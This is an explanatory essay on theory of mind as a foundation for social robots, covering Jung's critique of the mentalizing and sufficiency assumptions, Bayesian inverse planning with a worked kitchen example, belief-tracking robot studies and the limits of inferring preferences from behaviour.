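# Theory of Mind as a Foundation for Social Robots: The Mentalizing and Sufficiency Assumptions and Their Critics

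## What are the mentalizing and sufficiency assumptions, and where do they come from?

Social robots interact with people, for example by greeting them, handing them tools or moving among them in corridors, so they have to make some sense of what people are doing. For about twenty-five years, social robotics has taken its main account of how to do this from psychological work on theory of mind, which is the capacity to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states such as goals, beliefs and desires. Mentalizing is the process of working out another's mental states on a particular occasion.

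Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, illustrates the idea with two people who approach each other in a hallway. One raises a hand and moves it from side to side. The other recognises the motion as a wave, infers an intention to greet, and waves back. In this account, the social part of the encounter is the inference, which takes place in one person's head. Jung thinks this account is wrong about most social life, and that robotics has built it into methods whose designers never mention theory of mind. Whether Jung is right depends largely on what the hallway story assumes, which the history of the concept helps to show.

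### A chimpanzee, a piece of chocolate and two theories of mindreading

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states to others. They called a system of such attributions a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because one can use the system to predict what others will do. Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests and commercial television. Sarah watched four thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to get at bananas that were out of reach. The trainer froze the last five seconds of each tape, gave Sarah two photographs, and left the room. One photograph showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came from one problem, in which the actor had to take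 cement blocks off a box before moving it.

Premack and Woodruff preferred the explanation that Sarah saw somebody who wanted the bananas and knew how to get them, but they admitted that the experiment could not establish this. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked its usual next step without thinking about anyone's mind, which they called associationism. Or she might have imagined being in the cage and picked what she would do there, which they called empathy. Empathy still involves attributing a purpose to the actor, but no knowledge or belief. They proposed to test for it by changing the actor. If Sarah's choices varied with who was in the cage, the empathy explanation had to be wrong.

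The trainer left the room so that Sarah could not pick up inadvertent social cues, since live contact could have contaminated the results. Sarah had to read the mind of a person in a recording.

A person's purpose is fairly easy to infer from a scene with a banana in it. Beliefs are harder to isolate, because a person whose beliefs are true behaves just as the facts would lead anyone to expect. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner addressed this problem with a false-belief task, in which a character's belief doesn't match the facts. A child follows a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in one place and goes off to play. While he is away, his mother moves it. When Maxi comes back for his chocolate, the experimenter asks the child where he will look. A child who understands that Maxi has a false belief points to the old place, while one who answers from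 the facts points to the new one.

In Wimmer and Perner's study, none of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed correctly in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine, according to the abstract on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page. Forgetting explains little of this, since the four-to-six-year-olds had lost track of the original location in only about a fifth of the cases where they went wrong. Wimmer and Perner then continued the stories so that the returning character wanted either to deceive a rival about the object's location or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had correctly predicted where the character would search also correctly predicted where the character would send the other person 85% of the time. The character would send the friend to the old, empty place and, in trying to mislead the rival, would send the rival to where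 the object was.

Two standard accounts describe what a successful child is doing. According to theory-theory, the child applies general principles about minds, most of them tacit. The child reasons that people look for things where they believe them to be, and that Maxi, who believes the chocolate is in the old place, will therefore look there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* explains that supporters disagree about where the principles come from. Some think children arrive at them much as scientists do, by revising hypotheses that fail, and others think the principles mature in an innate mental module. According to the rival account, simulation, the child uses their own mind as a working model of another's. The child imagines having put the chocolate away and gone out, notices where they would go to fetch it, and attributes the result to Maxi. The empathy hypothesis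 about Sarah resembles simulation.

In both accounts, understanding Maxi happens inside whoever is watching him, and this similarity matters more here than the differences between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), in its 2025 revision, describes theory-theory as taking a "spectator's stance" towards other minds, with third-person prediction and explanation as the main job of everyday psychology. Simulation keeps this stance, but the spectator uses imagination instead of a theory.

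### From the nursery to the robotics laboratory

Theory of mind reached robotics through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, a 2000 conference paper that became a journal article in 2002, Scassellati argued that a robot must know about agents as well as objects to interact naturally with people, and looked to developmental psychology for the components it would need. Alan Leslie's model of the child's mind has separate mechanisms for mechanical events, for goal-directed actions, and for beliefs and attitudes. Simon Baron-Cohen's model has four modules. The first attributes goals to anything that moves by itself, the second detects eyes and works out where they are looking, the third combines these two outputs to establish that two agents are attending to the same thing, and the fourth represents beliefs, including false ones.

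The decomposition appealed to engineers because it divided "social intelligence", which was too vague to program, into specific tasks such as detecting gaze. Scassellati had implemented only the most basic tasks on Cog, an upper-torso humanoid robot: finding faces and eyes, and telling the motion of living things from that of objects. Attributing beliefs was still a plan. But the paper already proposed that a robot with a theory of mind would both recognise people's goals and desires and express its own internal state so that people could recognise it.

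Jung regards the 2002 article as the first systematic attempt of its kind, and traces the idea from there into work on dialogue, teamwork, gaze and emotion. In *Theory of Whose Mind?*, Elmadagli and Renoux (2026) sorted representative papers on artificial theory of mind by stated motive. Most aimed to support collaboration between people and machines or to give machines some form of social intelligence. They complain that the field treats theory of mind as an established fact about people, and that most of the work draws on the earliest wave of research, which studied preschool children.

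Some researchers have given robots false-belief tests like those used with children. Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2025), in *A Review of Theory of Mind and Robotics*, describe an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which two small humanoid robots face each other across a yellow box and a green box. A ladybird starts in the yellow box, and an experimenter moves it to the green one while one robot wears either an opaque or a transparent blindfold. The other robot then has to say where the blindfolded robot thinks the ladybird is and where it really is.

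According to Jung, the journal *Science Robotics* included theory of mind in its list of grand challenges in 2018. The official heading was broader. The abstract of *The grand challenges of Science Robotics* (2018), by Yang, Bellingham and colleagues, refers to social robotics, and Henschel, Hortensius and Cross (2020), in *Social cognition in the age of human robot interaction*, cite the challenge as social interaction. The link to Scassellati's work is still fairly clear, since he was one of the 2018 paper's seventeen authors.

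### The three assumptions

Jung's criticism extends beyond this explicit research programme to a general way of thinking about how people make sense of one another. The name for it, "ToMism", comes from *Against Theory of Mind*, a collection of critical essays edited by the psychologists Leudar and Costall (2009). Jung finds ToMism throughout robotics and divides it into three assumptions.

The inside-out assumption is that meaning starts in hidden mental states and is then expressed in behaviour. In the hallway, the greeting exists first as an intention, which the hand movement then conveys. Jung compares this to classical information theory, in which a sender encodes a message and a receiver decodes it. If the assumption is true, a robot needs a model of people's internal states to understand their behaviour, because those states give the behaviour its meaning. For people to understand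 the robot, it must likewise reveal the internal states behind its own behaviour. Jung sees this as the rationale for research on legible movement, explanation and expressive display.

Many people attribute goals without believing in inner items that correspond to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes among the "light-duty" versions of theory-theory, treats talk of beliefs and desires as a handy way of predicting what a system will do. An engineer who puts a variable called "goal" in a robot's software could take the same view. That is a fair position on the metaphysics, but it doesn't change the design, since the robot's computation still goes into estimating the variable.

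The mentalizing assumption is the claim that one can understand others only through some form of inference about their minds, and not through interaction itself. Jung borrows Leudar and Costall's broad description of this process as "inference, theorizing, simulation or some other kind of 'detour'", so theory-theory and simulation, though rivals, both rely on the assumption. It also makes understanding entirely the observer's task. A person who waves, for example, contributes nothing beyond the movement. On this view, a robot that reads people must model their internal states and infer them from what it observes, while a robot that people must read has to behave in ways that are legible or explainable in themselves, so that a person can tell what it is doing by watching it.

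The word "only" makes this a strong claim, and it is not obvious that many people hold it. Premack and Woodruff did not, since they objected to associationism only as a complete explanation and thought that expectations in highly familiar situations do come from existing associations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a milder view to theory and simulation theorists, that mindreading has a primary role in social understanding. The charge makes most sense as a criticism of practice, because researchers can endorse the milder view and still build systems as though the strong one were true.

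The sufficiency assumption holds that behaviour and its context already contain its meaning, so a passive observer could in principle work out that meaning just by watching. If so, whenever a robot misunderstands people, it lacks data, and the remedy is another camera, a better gaze tracker or a longer record of what the person did before. A robot that people must read has to pack all the relevant information into its behaviour, and its job is over once it has "expressed" that behaviour. Jung quotes Leudar and Costall in support of the inside-out and mentalizing assumptions, and points to the false-belief task for the sufficiency assumption.

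The task illustrates all three assumptions well because they are present in its design. The correct answer explains Maxi's movement by a belief in his head. Moving the chocolate is meant to ensure that the child can reach this answer only by considering that belief, not by relying on where the chocolate really is. The story supplies everything the child needs to answer. The child cannot ask Maxi anything or tell him that the chocolate has moved, and nothing the child does will affect what Maxi does next.

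Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, raise a related worry from within mindreading research. They argue that experimenters have mostly asked whether people have the ability at all, using tasks that make it as easy as possible to detect, and have neglected how people perform. The story about Maxi is simpler than real life, where he might have heard his mother open a drawer or might go and ask her.

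A defender can say that tests normally isolate one ability under artificial conditions, as an eye chart does, and nobody concludes from an eye chart that seeing consists of reading letters off a wall. This defends the task, but it works less well for the broader claims people went on to make. Antaki (2004), in *Reading minds or dealing with interactional implications?*, describes the theory-of-mind model as including the claims that people get along by reading minds and that one can measure how good they are at it by asking them to report what they and others believe. These claims turn a test of one ability into a theory of how people get along. In *Participants don't need theories*, Reddy and Morris go further and argue that theory-theory, by separating mind from behaviour, rules out a real test of itself through the study of what infants and toddlers do with other people. They hold that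 one comes to know minds as a participant.

Jung credits theory of mind with groundbreaking advances in robotics and disclaims any wish to dismiss it, but denies that modelling hidden mental states should be the primary foundation for robots' social abilities. Jung predicts that progress will plateau, with robots doing well where the problem really is to infer a hidden state and stalling elsewhere, because too little work has gone into what other situations require. Elmadagli and Renoux, by contrast, want social robotics to abandon theory of mind altogether.

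### Taking mentalizing and sufficiency apart

Jung presents the assumptions as parts of one paradigm, and they tend to occur together, since an observer who may only watch has little to go on except inference. But mentalizing concerns the kind of work that understanding takes, while sufficiency concerns where the information for that work is found. Accepting or rejecting each assumption gives four possible positions, which Jung does not lay out. All four are consistent, so neither assumption entails the other.

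| | Accepts sufficiency | Rejects sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts mentalizing | Passive intention recognition | A robot that infers minds but must probe or ask |
| Rejects mentalizing | Direct perception; a learned system that maps video straight to a response | The interactional approach |

The original version of the hallway story illustrates passive intention recognition. The robot detects the moving hand, the direction of the person's gaze and the empty corridor, computes that the person most likely intends a greeting, and waves. Hellou and colleagues describe a purer case, a program by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that observes an agent in a maze of doors and keys but never enters the maze itself. The program infers which of several gems the agent is trying to reach, even when the agent's plan fails.

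Suppose somebody is walking behind the robot. The wave could be for either of them, and studying the hand further will not show which. The robot slows, turns its head towards the person and says hello to see what happens. Its design still relies on mentalizing, because the robot is estimating an intention, but it cannot get the answer by watching alone. A robot by Vinanzi and colleagues, also in the review by Hellou and colleagues, works somewhat like this. To find a sticker in one of two hiding places, it must ask human informants, some of whom point to the wrong one. Over repeated rounds, it estimates how far to trust each informant and what each believes about the sticker. The experiment was about trust and did not test sufficiency, but the robot could hardly have learned whom to trust by observing the hiding places alone.

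The opposite combination is to drop mind-modelling but keep the assumption that an uninvolved observer can understand an interaction. Direct perception, the view that people can see some mental states in behaviour without inference, fits this description when taken by itself, because if friendliness is visible in a wave, an onlooker can see it too. So does a neural network that has learned from thousands of hallway videos to answer a wave with a wave and has no variable for anybody's intention. On the associationist explanation of Sarah's choices in 1978, she likewise needed only what was on the tape and did not attribute purposes. Jung's own example is a system by Mahadevan and colleagues (2024) in which a large language model suggests plausible next actions for a robot. Jung welcomes the system's lack of mental-state inference but objects that it still assumes an uninvolved observer could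 derive the meaning of what is going on.

Jung's wording of the mentalizing assumption refers to "some form of inference", as opposed to interaction, without specifying what the inference is about. If the assumption covers any inference, it also applies to the video network, because a network that classifies a gesture is inferring something. Mentalizing would then be hard to distinguish from the idea that one can understand people by observation alone, which is nearly the sufficiency assumption. The two assumptions are distinct only if mentalizing means inference about minds.

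The interactional approach rejects both assumptions. It designs robots to take part in, sustain and repair interaction rather than to reconstruct mental states. It draws on participatory sense-making, the view that people create understanding together through the interaction itself. A robot designed this way might half-raise an arm, then turn the movement into a greeting or abandon it, depending on what the person does next. Working examples are scarce. Jung points to a planner for autonomous cars by Sadigh and colleagues (2016) as a system that builds understanding by taking part in traffic, but concedes that such work covers only specific tasks like changing lanes. Whether the planner rejects both assumptions depends on what its model of the other driver contains.

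The robot that says hello to resolve an ambiguity and the robot that half-raises an arm may look much the same, but their designers reject sufficiency for different reasons. The designer of the first robot assumes that the wave was already meant for someone, and that the behaviour doesn't carry enough information to show whom. Jung holds the more radical view that the behaviour has no settled meaning at first and acquires one through the response. An ambiguous wave is evidence against sufficiency on either view, so ambiguity alone cannot establish Jung's.

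Evidence from machines that seem to manage without mentalizing needs the same care. Suppose a system with no representation of anyone's intentions waves back at all the right moments. If what it does counts as understanding, the example is evidence against the mentalizing assumption. But it supports the sufficiency assumption, because the system got everything it needed by watching. Jung cites large language models, which produce sensible replies by predicting a plausible continuation, as a sign that social interaction does not require mental-state inference. Even if they are such a sign, they do not support the further claim that meaning has to emerge between participants.

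## How does a robot infer what a person wants or believes?

A robot that only watches people usually infers their goals or beliefs by inverse planning, which means working out which goals or beliefs would have made the observed actions sensible. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes Bayesian theory of mind, a family of models built on this idea, as the mainstream way for machines to handle uncertainty about other minds.

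Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare the method to vision, which reverses computer graphics by recovering a scene from an image. Similarly, an observer with a model of how people plan can run it backwards to infer their goals and beliefs from their actions. This is harder than running the model forwards, because many combinations of goals and beliefs lead to the same movement. To choose among them, the observer needs prior assumptions about what people tend to want and know.

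### A mug in the dishwasher

Suppose a woman keeps her mug and her plates in a kitchen cupboard. While she is out, a robot sees somebody move the mug to the dishwasher and leave the plates where they are. When she comes home, the robot sees her walk to the cupboard. It has to work out what she wants and whether she knows where the mug is.

The robot starts with a list of possible explanations and a prior probability for each, which is how likely the explanation was before she did anything. For example, it might give 0.5 to her wanting a plate, 0.4 to her wanting the mug and not having seen it moved, and 0.1 to her wanting the mug and knowing where it went.

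Next, the robot needs the chance that she would walk to the cupboard under each explanation. It gets this from a noisily rational model, in which people usually choose better actions, with worse ones exponentially less likely:

P(action) = exp(β × value of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The value of an action is what the person expects to gain from it, minus the effort it takes. It depends on her beliefs, so opening a cupboard without the mug still has a high value for someone who thinks the mug is inside. The number β sets how reliably people pick the better action. When β is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows, they make fewer mistakes.

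If a woman can walk only to the cupboard or the dishwasher, β is 1, and the cupboard is worth 2.2 units more to her, she has a 0.9 chance of walking to the cupboard. The chance is the same whether she wants a plate or wants the mug and wrongly thinks it is still there. If she wants the mug and knows it was moved to the dishwasher, the values are reversed and the chance is 0.1.

The robot combines the two sets of numbers using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each prior by the matching chance, then divides each product by their total, 0.82, so that the results add up to one.

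| Explanation | Prior | Chance of walking to the cupboard | Prior × chance | After the walk | After she says she wants the mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a plate | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Wants the mug, missed the move | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Wants the mug, knows about the move | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The walk nearly rules out that she wants the mug and knows where it is. But it does nothing to separate the plate from the false belief, because she was equally likely to walk to the cupboard in either case. The odds between them were 5 to 4 before she moved and they are 5 to 4 afterwards. A sharper camera would not change that. When she says she wants the mug, the plate drops out and the probability of a false belief rises to about 0.97, so the robot can tell her to try the dishwasher. (This assumes that she means what she says and would be equally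 likely to say it whether or not she knew about the move.)

An onlooker could have overheard her remark, so the example doesn't refute the sufficiency assumption. If she says nothing, the robot can ask her, like the robot that said hello in the hallway. It could also wait to see whether she takes a plate, but by then it would be too late to save her the trip.

The result also depends on β. Doubling it to 2 would raise the final probability from 0.97 to more than 0.99. If β were zero, the walk would provide no information, and the probability of a false belief would be only 0.8 even after her remark. That 0.8 comes entirely from the priors.

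The robot can only infer explanations that are on its list. The 2009 model by Baker and colleagues assumed that agents know their surroundings, so it could not represent false beliefs. A robot built that way would assign the whole 0.5 probability that the woman wants the mug to the case in which she knows where it is. After her walk, it would be 90% sure that she wanted a plate, while a robot whose list included false beliefs would be 55% sure. If she is actually going to the cupboard to wipe the shelves, both robots will divide all their confidence among wrong explanations. A separate problem is whether behaviour could identify the right goal even from a complete list.

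### From mugs to food trucks

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) sets out a way to infer beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tests a model of this kind against human judgements.

In one example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks serve the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but only two can park there on any day. The student can see the Korean truck, but a building hides the other parking space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch an animation of this tend to conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck would be behind the building, although it never appears.

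To reach the same conclusion, the model treats the student as a planner who cannot see everything at once. From each position he sees whatever lies in his line of sight, he revises his beliefs accordingly, and he chooses his next step by weighing the food he hopes for against the effort of walking. For a single step, the calculation is:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

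The first term after the proportionality sign is the noisily rational model, the middle two describe what he sees and what he believes as a result, and the last is the prior. The mug example is a simplified version in which the robot has already worked out what the woman could have seen.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 animations and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally believed about the hidden space. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the student always knows the trucks' locations had correlations of 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. Another version, in which walking carries no penalty, did little better.

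A much simpler rival posed a stronger challenge to the model. It used a weighted score for whether the student was moving towards or away from each truck, with no representation of a mind. It predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model, at 0.77, but did worse on desires, at 0.62. Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions bunched into two clusters and that they had to refit its weights for each experiment. Still, its success with beliefs weakens the case for treating a good match with belief ratings as proof of mentalizing.

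The second experiment is stronger evidence, partly because nobody asked the participants about mental states. 176 people saw the path of a man looking for his favourite food cart and had to work out where three hidden carts were. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the motion score, even though the motion score now had 48 fitted weights. But the instructions already described most of a rational planner, because they told participants which carts the man preferred and that he would keep searching until he found the best one that was open.

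Both experiments measured agreement with observers, which is the bigger limitation for a robot. The student is a triangle on a path that the experimenters drew, so he had no real lunch preference for a model to infer. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may expect others to be more rational than they are, so a model could match observers' judgments of someone and still be wrong about that person. They also excluded five of their original 78 animations from the analysis because the behaviour in them did not fit a rational agent. A robot in a kitchen needs to be right about the woman, even when her behaviour makes little sense.

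The robot also has to make these inferences quickly. Bianco and Ognibene (2019), in *Transferring Adaptive Theory of Mind to social robots*, considered Baker's model too computationally demanding to use directly in live interaction. Exact planning under partial knowledge is intractable in general, though good approximations exist for small worlds like the food-truck campus.

### Robots that track a partner's beliefs

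Roboticists were already working on false beliefs in teams by the time the food-truck experiments appeared. In *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams Through Theory of Mind*, Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton (2011) designed a robot that responds to a teammate's unexpected action by simulating versions of the teammate with different knowledge or beliefs. It then looks for the version most likely to have produced the action. This is similar to inverse planning, with the simulated teammates as the candidate explanations. Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues, in *ACT-R/E*, describe a cognitive architecture for similar purposes, such as predicting that a person may forget something or cannot see everything the robot sees.

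Milliez and colleagues built a robot that told its human partner about things the partner had missed during a shared task. Bianco and Ognibene note that programmers had to supply by hand the robot's hypotheses about where an object might be when nobody could see it. Most robots of this kind dealt with a harmful false belief only once the task was under way. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023) present a planner that lets the robot anticipate, while still planning, that acting when its partner is out of the room may create a false belief, and take this into account.

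In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (2025), Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues provide direct evidence about how people respond to a robot that tracks their beliefs. They adapted Baker's model for a robot that carries out a shared task, and reduced the computation with hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns reusable solutions to subtasks by trial and error. The resulting model, which they call a hierarchical Bayesian theory of mind, tracks where the person thinks things are and which thing the person wants first.

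Their user study took place online, with 110 participants and a simulated robot. The job was to tidy away a teddy bear and a ball. Participants saw where the toys were, then fog covered the room and the toys swapped places. The robot asked whether to start on the left or the right. Each participant met one of four versions of it:

- The version that used both beliefs and desires went to the chosen spot, reported that someone seemed to have moved the toys, and asked which one to take.
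- The beliefs-only version reported the swap and picked up whatever was there.
- The desires-only version picked up the toy at the chosen spot and announced that this was the object the participant had suggested, which after the swap was false.
- The version that used neither went to the other spot and said it was picking up the object.

Participants rated the two belief-tracking robots as more transparent than the other two. The transparency score combined how well participants understood the robot, how well they could predict it and how well it met their expectations. Adding desires to beliefs made no significant difference to transparency or to how much theory of mind participants attributed to the robot. Average trust was highest for the beliefs-only robot, but it was significantly higher only than trust in the robot that used neither beliefs nor desires.

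These results cannot separate the benefit of tracking someone's beliefs from the benefit of telling them something useful. The two robots that did well were also the only two that mentioned the swap, in sentences the researchers had scripted. A robot with no model of the participant could have said the same thing by comparing the room with an old map and announcing every change, but Angelopoulos and colleagues did not include such a robot.

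The version that used neither beliefs nor desires is a weak baseline, since it asked for an instruction and then ignored it. Because the toys had changed places, the robot presumably went to the toy the participant wanted when it ignored the instruction. Participants still rated this version lower than the full version on picking up the item they had intended. They may have been judging what the robot said more than what it did.

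Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the inference itself less thoroughly, working through two scenarios in which a user wants the ball but is wrong about where it is. The model's estimates changed as one would hope, but by the last step they barely indicated which toy the user preferred. Only one toy was left, and the robot would fetch it whatever the user's preference, so that step gave no evidence of what the user wanted. The woman's walk to the cupboard likewise didn't show whether she wanted the plate or the mug.

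A sushi-making study by Buehler and colleagues, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe, looked at what people did as well as what they thought of the robot. When an assistant guided participants with a false belief about the ingredients to the right one, they recovered much earlier than participants who got no information. But the study again compared guidance with silence, and a hidden human operator controlled the robot.

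### Beliefs in a whole house

In the toy-tidying study, the software already had the location of every object. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that had only its own camera, its position and a map of how the house used to be. The robot follows a person from room to room and keeps two maps, one of where the objects probably are and one of where the person probably believes they are. When the robot sees the person, it estimates which way their body is facing and which objects they could see without walls blocking their view, then updates the person's map. If it loses sight of them for a while, it assumes a plausible route and fills in what they would have seen along it.

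Baker and colleagues distinguish between inferring a belief forward, from what someone has seen, and backward, from what they go on to do. The system by Kolb and colleagues only works forward, so none of this is inverse planning. In the mug example, it could have supplied the reason to think the woman missed the move, which is that she was out at the time, but it would have learned nothing from her walk to the cupboard.

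To test their method, Kolb and colleagues simulated a household in which the parents come home to find most of their belongings in the wrong places. A simulated person walked through the house for about a minute with the robot following. The robot's estimates of where the person thought each object was were off by about 0.36 metres on average. The study did not compare the method with a rival, but it does include a rough baseline. Kolb and colleagues also measured how far the person's beliefs were from the truth, which is the error a robot would make if it assumed that the person knew where everything was. That error was substantially larger.

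Replacing parts of the system with perfect information from the simulator barely changed the error, which stayed between 0.34 and 0.38 metres. Removing the guesses about the person's unseen route also made little difference. So in this scenario, neither the robot's vision nor its losing sight of the person was the main source of error.

However, the simulated person had perfect perception and updated their beliefs by the same rule the robot used to model them. Real people overlook things in plain sight and forget what they have seen. The 0.36 metres therefore measures how well the robot can reconstruct what a person could have seen, which is easier than knowing what they noticed. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, but only as a demonstration.

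In a further test, they gave a language model the objects that the person was wrong about and an activity, such as cooking or doing laundry, and asked which objects the robot should mention. With the most precise prompt they tried, 77% of the objects the model picked were relevant, and it picked 41% of all the relevant objects. The corresponding figures for random selection were 8% and 50%. Random selection is a weak baseline, and the test supplied the activity, so the system did not have to infer what the person wanted to do.

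Both this study and the one with the toys are built around a false belief, as the story about Maxi was. That is a reasonable way to test whether a system can track beliefs, but it doesn't show how often people at home have false beliefs that matter to what they are doing. A robot that is good at spotting false beliefs could also be a nuisance, for example by interrupting someone who is reading to say that the scissors have moved.

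### Knowing when to keep quiet

In *MindHelper*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a benchmark of simulated homes. Only some episodes call for help, and a false belief alone is not a reason to step in. In one example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing until he looks for the apple and fails to find it, and then fetch it from the refrigerator. In other episodes, the person has an unstated goal that they cannot complete.

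The MindClaw system keeps a table that records where objects are separately from where each person believes they are. At each step, a dispatcher decides whether to update the table, reason about someone's mental state, generate an action or do nothing. The system acts on a mismatch between belief and reality only if it judges that the mismatch is blocking what the person is trying to do.

Zhang and colleagues compared MindClaw with general-purpose models that received the same ongoing observations and had to decide for themselves when to act. MindClaw stepped in at the right time in about 36% of the episodes that called for help, compared with 12% for the best general-purpose model. It completed the task in 14.4% of episodes, compared with 3.8% for GPT-5.4, the next best. MindClaw almost never intervened when it should have stayed silent, but neither did most of the other models, because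 they rarely intervened at all. One of them stayed silent in every episode, so it got a perfect score for restraint and 50% on the measure that averages restraint with timely help.

MindClaw outperforms the other systems by a wide margin but still fails most of the time. The comparison also favored MindClaw, which had a structured memory and a set of rules drawn from successful and failed practice runs, while the general models worked from prompts alone. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two commercial systems tested, so the low scores may not reflect what a general model can do now.

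The result most relevant to mentalizing is that MindClaw's task completion fell from 14.4% to zero when its belief table was removed. This is weaker evidence for representing beliefs than it appears, because the dispatcher relies on the table to decide what to do next, and without it failed to call for an action in 76% of the cases that needed one. Removing the practised rules was nearly as damaging, cutting task completion to 3.1%. These results show that MindClaw depends on its table. To show that the task itself requires one, Zhang and colleagues would need to compare MindClaw with a system designed to work without beliefs, such as one that keeps a plain log of who was in the room when each object moved.

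The people in MindHelper are simulated too, and the benchmark sets in advance the period when help counts as timely. In a real kitchen, whether help was timely would partly depend on David, who might welcome the apple or prefer to find it himself.

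## Can behaviour alone reveal what a person wants?

The robot in the kitchen could narrow down what the woman wanted because its designers had given it a noisily rational model of how people choose. On a strict reading of the sufficiency assumption, a robot should be able to do this without being given such a model, just by watching for long enough, but this claim fails when tested mathematically.

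### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function, which is a numerical description of what an agent wants, from the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine finds behaviour that scores well on it. The inverse problem resembles the inverse planning in the mug example, but the kitchen robot had a short list of candidates, whereas here the candidates can include every reward function anyone could write down for the situation.

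The method appeals to roboticists because people find it hard to put what they want into numbers. For example, someone who can't specify what makes a kitchen well kept can still keep one that way while a robot watches. Skalse and Abate (2022) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inferred reward function need not match the person's real one if the robot will only copy them. The difference matters a great deal if the robot is supposed to serve the person's aims in ways they haven't demonstrated.

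Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the problem into three parts. The policy is what a person does in every possible situation. The reward function is what the person wants. The planner turns the reward function into the policy, and it includes all the person's biases, blunders and habits. The robot sees only the policy and has to work out both the reward function and the planner from it.

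### The longer corridor

Suppose a man always walks to his office by the longer of two corridors. A delivery robot has to park a trolley in one of them and should keep the one he prefers clear. At least three explanations fit his behaviour.

| Explanation | Reward for the long corridor | Reward for the short corridor | How he chooses | Where the robot should park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Short corridor |
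| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Long corridor |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the long corridor whatever the rewards | Either |

Watching him for another year would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows his whole policy, including what he would do if the long corridor flooded and what he would say if the robot asked him. A rational man would give the answer that got him the corridor he likes, an anti-rational man would give the answer that got him the one he hates, and a man of pure habit would give the same answer whatever he felt.

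The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the robot does, it cannot rule out a reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

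Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help an observer choose between these explanations, even though most people would call the anti-rational man absurd. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to reproduce the man's policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But that program needs only a few more lines to become any of the explanations in the table, so they are all about as short as an explanation can be. The habit explanation adds a planner that always outputs this policy. The rational one awards a point for each action the policy contains and has the man pick whatever scores highest. The anti-rational one reverses both signs, so each of those actions loses a point and the man picks whatever scores lowest.

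The rational explanation in this form is no more sensible than the others, because it treats everything the man does as exactly what he wanted. If he trips on a step in the long corridor, he wanted to trip. A believable account might say that he enjoys the windows, overestimates how crowded the short corridor is, and is sometimes too deep in thought to notice the step. That account has to record how large each of his biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it will be longer than the degenerate explanations, because real biases are untidy. In one study they cite, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.

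Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity cannot separate a believable account from one in which the man has the opposite wants and the opposite way of choosing, because reversing two signs adds almost nothing to a program's length. This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest. Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem either.

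### How good do the assumptions have to be?

People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these "normative assumptions" from observation alone. The kitchen robot's designers also made a normative assumption, that β is positive, so the robot never considered that the woman might be anti-rational. Her walk was equally consistent with that possibility, because reversing the sign of β and of every value in the formula for the noisily rational model leaves every probability unchanged.

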